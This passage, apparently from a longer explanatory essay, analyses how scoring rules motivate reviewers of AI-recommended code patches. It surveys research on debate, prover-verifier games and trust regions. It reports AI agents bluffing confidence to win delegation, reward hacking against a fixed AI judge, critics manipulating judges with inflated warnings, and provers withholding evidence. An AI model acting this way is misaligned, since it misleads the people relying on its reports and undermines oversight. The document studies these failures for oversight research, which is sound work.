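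They admit that a promise to randomise is hard to believe. Their example is a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two developers to score the forecasts. A team that has just read a damning review has a similar reason to skip the random merge. If reviewers expect the team to skip it, they can again avoid being scored by reporting a low probability.

### Auditing rejected patches

For some recommendations, the team can learn the outcome without accepting them. It might run a rejected patch in an isolated copy of the system or ask a senior engineer to examine it. It then scores merged patches without adjustment, audits a random share q of the rejected ones, and divides the audited scores by q. The expected score and, for a given q, the variance are the same as before, but the audit doesn't expose users to faulty patches.

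With the stakes above, merging a patch that has a 0.5 chance of being correct loses 4 on average. Auditing the patch is better if the audit costs less than 4 and is as reliable as a real trial. Cheap audits also allow a larger q, which reduces the variance. A bank has no equivalent for loans, since the only sure way to learn whether someone will repay is to lend to them.

The division by q is essential. Suppose the bar is 0.5 and the team audits 5 percent of rejected patches but pays the ordinary score on them. A reviewer who believes 0.8 expects a payoff of −0.500 from reporting 0.8 but only −0.035 from reporting just under 0.5, because 95 percent of rejected patches are not audited and score zero.

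### What the theorems on decision markets prove

Work on the economics of this problem began with choices among several actions. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied an expert who predicts how likely each action is to succeed. The decision maker takes the action with the highest prediction and sees only its outcome. They proved that when the report fully determines the decision, no payment rule can make it strictly best for the expert to report honestly on every action. The expert's pay doesn't change if they alter the prediction for an action that still won't be taken.

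An expert can still be paid in a way that rewards honesty about the chosen action. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a payment found by Othman and Sandholm, which is 2r − r² if the chosen action succeeds and −r² if it fails. This is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. An honest expert with belief p expects p², so they want the decision maker to choose the action most likely to succeed. In the earlier example of two fixes, where a plain log score rewarded recommending the one certain to fail, the expected payment is 0.64 for the good fix and 0 for the bad one. No finite success bonus makes the log score favor the action more likely to succeed at every belief, but a bonus of 4.6 is enough if reports must lie between 0.01 and 0.99.

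Chen and Kash extended the analysis to random decisions and to more than two outcomes, and they characterised every proper payment in this setting. Their theorem also allows a version of the log score that needs no random merges. With a merge threshold of t, the team pays nothing for a report below t. For a report of t or more, it merges the patch and pays

ln(r/t) if the patch is correct, and ln((1 − r)/(1 − t)) if it is faulty.

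This payoff is the restricted log score from earlier, shifted so that reporting the acceptance threshold t scores 0 whatever happens. Rejecting a patch also scores 0, so the team doesn't need to find out whether a rejected patch was correct. If t is 0.5, a reviewer who thinks a patch has a 0.8 chance of being correct expects to score 0.193 by reporting 0.8. If t is 0.9, the same reviewer would expect −0.095 from reporting 0.95, so they reject the patch and score 0. The drawback is that reviewers have no incentive to distinguish between beliefs below t, such as 0.85 and 0.05 when t is 0.9. For a team that only wants good merge decisions, that seems much better than merging bad patches at random.

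The problem is harder in decision markets, where several experts revise a forecast in turn and each is paid for improving on the last one. Chen and colleagues imagine a market that gives developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. The last expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they improved only the forecast for A. By pretending that B's chance is below 70 percent, the expert can get A hired and, under a log score, expect to earn 0.022.

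Othman and Sandholm proved that no payment prevents this when the manager always hires whoever has the highest forecast. Chen and colleagues later proved more generally that a payment can make honesty strictly best if and only if every action has a positive probability of being chosen. Their 2014 paper shows that nearly the same requirement applies to a single expert who predicts the result of every action, with exceptions only for rare, isolated reports.

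*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposed another way around the impossibility, which is to use several predictors. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) summarises the method, which pays each of two predictors their own score minus the other's. Suppose two reviewers both believe 0.8. If both are honest, each gets 0. A reviewer who lies to get the patch rejected also gets 0, and one who lies about a patch that the team merges expects a negative payoff. If both report 0.1 to avoid a score, either could gain by reporting honestly, provided this is enough to get the patch merged. The proof assumes that the two have the same beliefs. If one knows more about some patches than the other, that reviewer has a reason to get those patches merged.

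### When the report changes the outcome

McCarthy (1956) assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event. A team violates this assumption most clearly when it records whether the reviewer accepted the patch instead of whether the patch was correct. A reviewer who always accepts and reports a probability of 1 then gets the maximum score of 0 every time. Always rejecting and reporting 0 works equally well if the team scores rejections. The team could record the wrong outcome by accident, for example if a database marks every merged patch as a success.

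Reviewers also have a reason to misreport when their reports only partly influence the record. Suppose the person who fills in the record checks four patches in five properly and marks each of the others correct with probability r, the probability the reviewer reported. If the reviewer believes a patch has a 0.8 chance of being correct, the chance that it is recorded as correct is 0.64 + 0.2r. An honest report of 0.8 matches that chance exactly, but the report with the best expected score is about 0.855. Raising the report above 0.8 makes the likelier outcome even more likely, and the expected log score is higher when the outcome is more predictable.

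A report can also change the outcome it predicts, sometimes in a way that makes every possible report inaccurate. Suppose a patch has a 0.8 chance of working as it stands and a 0.97 chance after repair, and the team repairs any patch with a report below 0.9. Any report below 0.9 then leads to a repair, which raises the chance to 0.97, while the team merges the patch unrepaired after any higher report, leaving the chance at 0.8.

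*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that asking for conditional forecasts removes this contradiction. The reviewer states one probability for the patch merged as it stands and another for the repaired patch. Both can be accurate as long as the report affects the outcome only through the team's choice.

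They also prove that ordinary proper scores generally still fail. Suppose a patch has a 0.92 chance of success unrepaired and a 0.97 chance repaired. If the reviewer reports honestly, the team merges the patch as it stands, and the reviewer's expected log score is −0.279. If the reviewer instead reports 0.85 for the unrepaired patch, the team repairs it, and the expected score rises to −0.135. The log score therefore rewards the reviewer for causing an unnecessary repair.

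Among other solutions, Boeken and colleagues propose penalising the reviewer by an unbiased estimate of how far the forecast was from the probability it brought about. If a report r leads to a probability m, and the team could observe two independent outcomes Y₁ and Y₂, then −(r − Y₁)(r − Y₂) would average −(r − m)². An accurate report gets 0 on average however uncertain the outcome, so the reviewer has no reason to steer towards predictable outcomes. But each patch has only one outcome, so the team can't calculate this payoff. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, no fixed number of right-or-wrong outcomes gives an unbiased estimate.

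### When the record is sometimes wrong

Now suppose that the report affects nothing, but 10 percent of records are wrong at random. The chance that the record says "correct" is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

so a reviewer with a belief of 0.9 does best by reporting 0.82. This is an honest report about the record. The team can recover the belief by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8, as long as the reviewer knew about the errors and allowed for them.

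Reviewers who don't allow for recording errors can lose a lot under the log score. If 10% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a reviewer who knows that every patch is correct should report 0.9, for an expected score of −0.325. Reporting 0.999 instead lowers the expected score to −0.692, about the same as answering 0.5 every time.

Recording errors also weaken the incentive to investigate. When 10 percent of records are wrong, the assistant's verdict in the earlier example is worth only 0.107 to the reviewer, down from 0.173.

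The team could instead correct the payment, so that its average over the errors equals the log score for the true outcome. If the record says "correct", the corrected payment is

[0.9 ln r − 0.1 ln(1 − r)]/0.8,

and if it says "faulty", the two logarithms change places. This makes reporting the belief itself optimal, but only if the team has the error rate right. If the true rate is 5 percent, a reviewer who is certain can raise their expected payment without limit by reporting closer and closer to 1. Asking for a prediction of the record and converting it afterwards is safer, since a wrong error rate then distorts only the conversion.

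Neither method works well when error rates differ between patches. Automated tests may miss 30 percent of faults in one part of a program and 2 percent in another. A reviewer who knows these rates will adjust their reports to match, but a team that doesn't know them can't recover the reviewer's beliefs from the reports.

### When an AI sets the label

If an AI checker decides whether a patch was correct, the scoring rule rewards the reviewer for predicting the checker's verdict. Suppose a reviewer finds a subtle flaw and believes the patch has only a 0.3 chance of being correct, but expects the checker to miss the flaw and approve the patch with probability 0.9. The reviewer's expected score is −0.325 for reporting 0.9 and −1.119 for reporting 0.3. Honest reporting lowers the reviewer's expected score most when they have noticed something the checker will miss, which is also when the team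 most needs to know what they think of the patch.

A checker built on the same model as the assistant is likely to miss many of the same flaws, so a correction for random errors will not help. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) cites evidence that language models acting as judges favour text they recognise as their own. The assistant's developer would also be a poor source of labels, because it gains from a high success rate. In both cases, the reviewers' reports could match the labels perfectly. A calibration check against those labels would then show no problem, and the team would overestimate the assistant's reliability.

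### Settling the score against an outside label

Della Penna studies advisers whose reports influence both a decision and the label that determines the advisers' pay. A reviewer's report should affect whether the team merges the patch, but not the later judgement of whether merging was right. But an AI judge might read the reviewer's summary before setting the label. Della Penna proposes producing each adviser's label so that the adviser's report can affect it only through the decision.

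The separation will rarely be perfect, so Della Penna measures how much a leak matters. Let ε be the largest difference between the probability that the actual label says "correct" and the probability that a trusted label would. Let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments, and let D be the most the adviser could gain from changing the decision. Then a lie cannot pay if its expected cost under the trusted label exceeds

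D + 2Lε.

Half of the 2Lε comes from advisers changing their own labels and half from advisers telling a biased judge what it favours. Della Penna proves that no smaller multiple of Lε is enough for every payment.

An unrestricted log score has no finite L, so the result gives no guarantee for it. If reports must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, L is about 4.6. With ε at 0.02 and a reviewer who has no interest in the decision, the limit is 0.184. If that reviewer believes 0.8, this rules out only reports below about 0.51 or above about 0.96. The actual distortion may be much smaller than this worst case. For example, a fixed bias of two percentage points in favour of "correct" would move this reviewer's best report only to 0.82. But small lies barely lower the expected log score, so the result cannot rule out all of them if there is any leak at all.

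Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but it does not help against a corrupted label, because doubling the payment doubles both the cost of lying and the gain from manipulating the judge. The team has to reduce ε instead, for example by auditing a random share of cases with the trusted label. With ε at 0.05, ruling out every lie that costs at least 0.2 would require auditing more than 56 percent of cases. Advisers must not be able to influence their chance of an audit. This scheme does not divide the payment by that chance, so they would lie wherever audits were rare.

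Della Penna says the approach stops working if the team always follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the action it took, because the report then determines which outcome gets a label. Protecting the label from the adviser doesn't fix this, so the team still needs one of the remedies above, such as random acceptance or joint scoring. Della Penna also notes that an independent label can be wrong. An outside judge can make consistent errors, and one person who controls several reviewer accounts can use one to influence the label for another.

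### When the truth never arrives

Sometimes nobody will find out whether a recommendation was right, as when an AI suggests how to organise a large program and the team can try only one design. The team can then score the report against a substitute for the outcome, but each substitute depends on assumptions that the team cannot test with the scores. The table adapts Della Penna's list of label sources.

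| Substitute | What the team must assume | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests or another proxy | The proxy tracks correctness equally well for all recommendations | Reviewers predict the proxy's blind spots |
| A later, better-informed reviewer | The later reviewer judges independently | The first reviewer influences who is chosen or what they read |
| Other reviewers' verdicts | Their mistakes are independent and they answer honestly | Collusion and shared mistakes |
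| A judge who weighs submitted evidence | Reviewers submit what they know | Withheld evidence or a manipulated judge |

Another reviewer's verdict is often the easiest outcome to record. Suppose a second reviewer gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time, whether or not the patch is correct. A first reviewer who thinks the patch has a 0.8 probability of being correct should then report a 0.68 probability that the second reviewer will call it correct, and the team can convert this back to 0.8. But the two reviewers could also agree to approve everything and report near certainty, which would earn them almost the maximum payoff without reading the code. Even without such an agreement, if both are persuaded by the same misleading explanation from the assistant, each will correctly predict that the other approves.

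Leaving a reviewer's own answer out of the label matters more as the group grows. Della Penna compares two ways of paying advisers who each have an independent signal that is right 80 percent of the time, in a model where majority votes settle the facts. The first bases everyone's pay on the group's decision and the eventual truth. With payments between 0 and 1, an adviser who deliberately gives the wrong answer loses at most 0.32 in a group of 3 and 0.026 in a group of 11, where one vote rarely changes the result. The second pays an adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others, so an adviser who deliberately answers wrong loses 0.36 in a group of 3 and 0.58 in a group of 11. Because the second method doesn't use the truth, it works only if the others are honest and their mistakes are independent.

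Combining substitutes can help, because under the log score each added source strengthens the incentive to the extent that it carries new information about what the reviewer knows. But checking each source separately for the reviewer's influence is not enough. Della Penna gives an example with two labels that each look like a fair coin toss whatever the adviser does. The labels match when the adviser is honest and differ when the adviser lies, so the adviser fully controls a score based on whether they match.

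## What does the payoff achieve when the AI wants to be accepted?

The examples so far took the assistant's behaviour as fixed, but an AI may "want" its recommendations accepted. This means only that its training rewards acceptance or that its owner earns money from it. For example, its developer might train it on approvals or charge for each merged patch. The AI's recommendations may then depend on how the reviewer will respond, and the log score pays only the reviewer.

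### An honest reviewer and an uninformative AI

Return to the reviewer whose belief is 0.6 before hearing from the assistant. The assistant's own check comes out well for two thirds of patches, which then have a 0.8 chance of being correct, and badly for the rest, which have a 0.2 chance. Suppose the assistant always says "merge" after a good check, and also says it after a share x of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer who hears "merge" should then believe

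(1.6 + 0.2x)/(2 + x).

| Share of bad checks hidden (x) | Belief after "merge" | Value of the message to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The last column shows the mutual information between the message and the outcome, in units of log score. In every row, the reviewer does best under the log score by reporting what they believe, but the score gives the assistant no reason to choose one row over another.

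If a higher report makes a merge more likely, the assistant does best by always sending a message that produces the highest report, so all the messages it uses lead to the same report. In equilibrium, where each side does its best given what the other does, the reviewer therefore learns nothing and stays at 0.6. Paying the reviewer ten times as much doesn't change this, because 0.6 is already the honest report.

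The payment still protects the team by giving reviewers a reason to learn the assistant's habits. As in the earlier example, a reviewer who believes every "merge" and reports 0.8 scores worse on average than one who reports 0.6, the actual share of correct patches. If a correct patch gains the team 1 and a faulty one loses it 3, merging is worthwhile only when the probability that the patch is correct exceeds 0.75. The first reviewer would therefore lead the team to merge everything, at an average loss of 0.6 per patch, while the second would lead it to reject everything and lose nothing. But the team would also give up the good patches that an honest assistant could have identified.

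This result assumes that the two meet once, that the reviewer can't check the message, and that nobody argues the other side.

### Why reputation is not enough

An AI that works with the same person repeatedly has a reputation to lose. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to try it, which costs her less. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It earns its fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. Some agents always report honestly and others report whatever earns the most, and the user doesn't know which kind she has. She sees how well the agent does only when she delegates.

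Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would take a high report to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust if it failed.

An agent that cares enough about future fees may bluff on only some hard tasks, but it never stops bluffing entirely. If a single failure could end the user's trust, the agent bluffs more often the more honest and able the user thinks it is. If its reputation would survive a failure, it bluffs every time. An agent could also hide a likely failure by reporting low confidence, since the user then learns nothing about it. But the agent gains from understating its confidence on easy tasks only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are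 honest.

A language model then played the agent and was told its true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98 percent of the easy ones. It bluffed less than the theory predicts. In situations where the only equilibrium is to claim high confidence on every hard task, it did so on about 72 percent of them. One reason is that it estimated a 68 percent chance that the user would accept a report of high confidence, when she was certain to accept.

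Suppose half of an assistant's patches have a 0.9 chance of being correct and half have a 0.3 chance. If the assistant is honest, a patch it rates high has a 0.9 chance of being correct. If it bluffs at the measured rates, that chance is 0.68, and a patch it rates low has a 0.32 chance. A reviewer who is paid by the log score and faces the bluffing assistant should report 0.68 and 0.32. Bluffing reduces the value of the assistant's message to the reviewer from 0.205 to 0.047.

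In a further test, the model had to estimate its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the researchers simply asked for an estimate, and by 19 points in the game. When it reported confidence of 90 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent of the time in it.

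Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what an honest agent would have added. A user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed would still lose about 48 percent. That knowledge recovers only 29 percent of the first user's loss, because the reports no longer contain the rest of the information. Both users are modeled with formulas and are not real people, but the well-informed one forms exactly the beliefs that a log score rewards.

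### Recommendations that the reviewer can check

An AI can easily claim that a broken patch works, but it can't easily fake a test that the reviewer can run. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study whether an AI rewarded only for a "yes" can learn to supply such evidence. They train two neural networks, a verifier and a prover. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, which is the log score with its sign reversed. The prover sends the verifier a message and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the right answer is.

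In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learns to look there. When there is no plus, the prover sends those of the most convincing spot it can find, and the verifier answers no. A reliable arrangement has to be complete, meaning some prover can always convince the verifier of a true "yes", and sound, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one.

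Whether the networks reach such an arrangement depends on which one settles on its strategy first. If the prover does, its best strategy is to reveal nothing. In the patch example, an assistant whose payoff is the logarithm of the reviewer's report gets ln 0.6, or −0.511, if it says nothing useful. If it honestly reveals the result of its check, it gets ln 0.8 two thirds of the time and ln 0.2 one third of the time, an average of −0.685. The reviewer's belief averages 0.6 either way, but honesty lowers the average payoff because a logarithm falls more when the belief drops than it rises when the belief goes up by the same amount. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

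An assistant that cares only about reaching a fixed acceptance threshold would reveal a little more. With a threshold of 0.75, its best fixed policy is to hide about 18 percent of bad checks, which lowers the reviewer's belief after a "merge" recommendation to exactly 0.75. The reviewer's expected log score rises by 0.128, but the team gains nothing, because merging a patch exactly at the threshold is worth no more than rejecting it.

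The result is much better if the verifier settles on its strategy first, before either side has seen the question. For example, the team might announce that reviewers will give a high probability only to patches that come with a runnable test of the claimed fix, which gives an assistant that wants acceptance a reason to write such tests. Anil and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever a complete and sound rule exists, every equilibrium of this verifier-first game is complete and sound. If both sides choose at once, a complete and sound outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends nothing useful, because neither side can improve on it by changing its strategy alone.

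The log score by itself doesn't give the reviewer this first move. A reviewer who studies a finished assistant's habits and reports the resulting belief is responding to a strategy the developer has already chosen. To move first, the team has to decide, before the developer trains the assistant, what evidence it will accept.

Verifiers trained this way stayed reliable when the researchers froze them and optimised messages directly to fool them, while verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. So a reviewer's good scores with a helpful assistant are weak evidence of how well they would do with one trying to get a bad patch merged.

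Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that the verifier-first theorem depends on narrow assumptions, including a prover that sends one message and never randomises. Without these assumptions, being an equilibrium no longer guarantees that an arrangement is reliable, or the reverse. They let the verifier ask questions over several rounds and changed the training objective from minimising its average loss to minimising its chance of error on the worst case. With these changes, the reliable arrangements are again exactly the approximate equilibria of the game in which the verifier moves first.

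The second change exposes a weakness of any average score, including the log score. A reviewer may score well on average across a thousand patches and still approve every patch that has one particular kind of fault. An assistant rewarded for acceptance has an incentive to find that kind of fault.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several arrangements on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o models acted as provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as verifiers. The two question-and-answer arrangements raised accuracy by about 11 percent over a verifier trained alone, and most arrangements reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. But the training minimised average errors, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these verifiers.

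### Giving the AI an opponent

Some claims are hard to check even by asking questions. In debate, a second expert argues against the first and has a reason to point out what the first one hides. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one expert, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the judge in consultancy, as our reviewer has been throughout.

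The clearest test with human experts is the debate study by Michael and colleagues. Its 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. They were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. The judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. In a debate, two people who could read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. In a consultancy, one person argued for an answer that was correct half the time.

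After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's final score was the base-2 log score minus 0.05 for each extra round.

Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to their answer, so the debaters, like our assistant, gained from being believed. Pay was hourly, so the incentive to score well came from the leaderboards of average scores. The screen showed judges the score they would get if either answer were correct.

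| Setting | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Judges had the same scoring rule in every setting, so the payoff can't explain why they did better in human debates than in human consultancies. In debates, an opponent made it harder to hide evidence. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The 10-point difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancies partway through the study, when the mix of participants had changed.

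Judges in human consultancies were right 74 percent of the time, but their average score was worse than the −1 they would have got by saying 50 percent at the start and stopping. Part of the shortfall is the penalty for extra rounds, which averaged at most 0.2. The rest comes from overconfidence. If these judges had always given 74 percent to the answer they favoured, they would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty.

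The penalty makes another round worthwhile only if the judge expects to gain at least 0.05 bits from it. Judges gained more than that per round on average in human debates, but far less in the other three settings, where they continued for longer. They may have hoped to learn more than they did, or the hourly pay may have given them little reason to stop.

Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95 percent confident were right only 88 percent of the time. A judge who reports 99 percent but is right 88 percent of the time loses an average of about 0.28 bits per question compared with reporting 88 percent, which is more than the penalty for five extra rounds. Feedback after every debate did not remove this overconfidence.

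The GPT-4 results are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74 percent when it argued for the right one.

### Debates between newer models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Talking to a single consultant left accuracy about the same, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after. The two groups' final accuracy differs by nine points, which could be chance with only about 100 people in each group.

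People's confidence was informative but too high. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61 percent of answers given after reading a debate were correct, compared with 75 percent of those given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A log score would have penalised these people heavily if they had reported their confidence as probabilities.

Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably. With no beliefs planted in advance, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

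*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones barely changed. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. For a team reviewing patches, this suggests that one independent critique may be more useful than a long exchange. But the critic was free to agree, so the study is weaker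 evidence about an opponent who gains from winning.

These studies used existing models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker AI judge, which stayed the same throughout training, voted eight times on each answer, and the model's reward was the share of votes that called the answer correct. As training went on, the judge approved more answers while fewer were correct. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is what we should expect when an AI gains from acceptance and the judge doesn't adapt.

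Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, trained from the same model, that earned the votes the solver lost. The judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. The peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a team without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

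The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. They worry that the word limit may also keep out useful criticism. A judge paid by the log score would have a reason to learn to discount such tactics, but the judge in this experiment did not learn.

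### A good score can hide a weak arrangement

The lazy reviewer from earlier reports 0.99 for every patch because 99 percent of them are correct. This earns the reviewer a good average log score, but the assistant would get the same 0.99 for a faulty patch, so the arrangement gives it no reason to recommend only good ones.

For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that researchers should not rank oversight methods by the judge's score. In OpenTrust, a method they describe, the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models mostly answer truthfully, OpenTrust would score higher than methods in which a weak judge has to think, even though it involves no oversight.

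Their alternative is the agent score difference, the gap between what the AI earns by arguing for the true answer and for the false one. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is

ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust, the judge believes the AI completely in both, so the difference is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. The reviewer who always reports 0.99 also produces a difference of 0.

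The measure requires an AI that will lie on request and questions with known answers. A team could test its reviewers by planting faulty patches with persuasive recommendations and comparing the reviewers' reports on these with their reports on sound patches. The result would depend on how well the planted recommendations imitate those of an AI that has learned to deceive.

In their experiment on grade-school mathematics, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used Brier scores, for which the largest possible difference is 2. Debate produced differences of about 1.4, and a judge who ignored the AI produced 1.24. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, produced only 0.28 to 0.37, so it made the judge easier to mislead. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that could solve many of the problems itself. The pattern may differ when the judge knows much less than the AI.

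### Limiting how far the AI can move the report

A team may have no opponent for the AI and no way to check its claims. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask how much to rely on an adviser that reports its belief truthfully with a known probability α and otherwise might say anything. They look for the rule with the best guaranteed payoff, assuming a misaligned adviser sends the most harmful messages it can.

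The best rule uses a trust region, which for a yes-or-no question is a range of probabilities around the starting belief. The person accepts any report inside the range as given and replaces any report outside it with the nearer end of the range. They then combine the result with their own evidence in the usual way. Extreme reports are dangerous because a truthful adviser seldom has grounds for one, while a misaligned adviser would send them often if people believed them.

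Dworczak and Smolin solve an example in which a doctor and an AI have independent evidence about whether a patient is sick. The starting belief is one half, the AI's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly.

| Chance that the AI is truthful (α) | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | none |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
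| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

When α is 0.9, the doctor treats an AI report of 0.97 as 0.76. If the doctor's own evidence gives a probability of 0.8, the combined belief is about 0.93, compared with 0.99 if the doctor trusted the AI completely.

In this symmetric case, the limits are the same for any smooth, strictly proper payoff that treats the two answers alike, so a reviewer paid by the log score who plans for the worst case would use them too. Without limits, a misaligned AI could report certainty that a faulty patch is correct, and a reviewer who trusted it would receive an infinite penalty.

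When the person has no evidence of their own and can only accept or reject, the best rule is almost always to trust every report or none. In the earlier example, the assistant's check leaves a patch with a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of being correct. If the team gains 1 from a correct patch and loses 1 from a faulty one, it should follow the assistant only if α exceeds about 0.67. If it instead loses 3 from a faulty patch, α must exceed about 0.85. At lower values, the team gets a better guarantee by ignoring the assistant and merging every patch in the first case or rejecting every patch in the second.

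These rules guard against an AI that might mislead in either direction. An AI that gains only from acceptance has no reason to understate the quality of a good patch, unless discouraging reports earn it trust for later. If the reviewer is confident that acceptance is the AI's only motive, they can take its discouraging reports at face value and limit only the encouraging ones.
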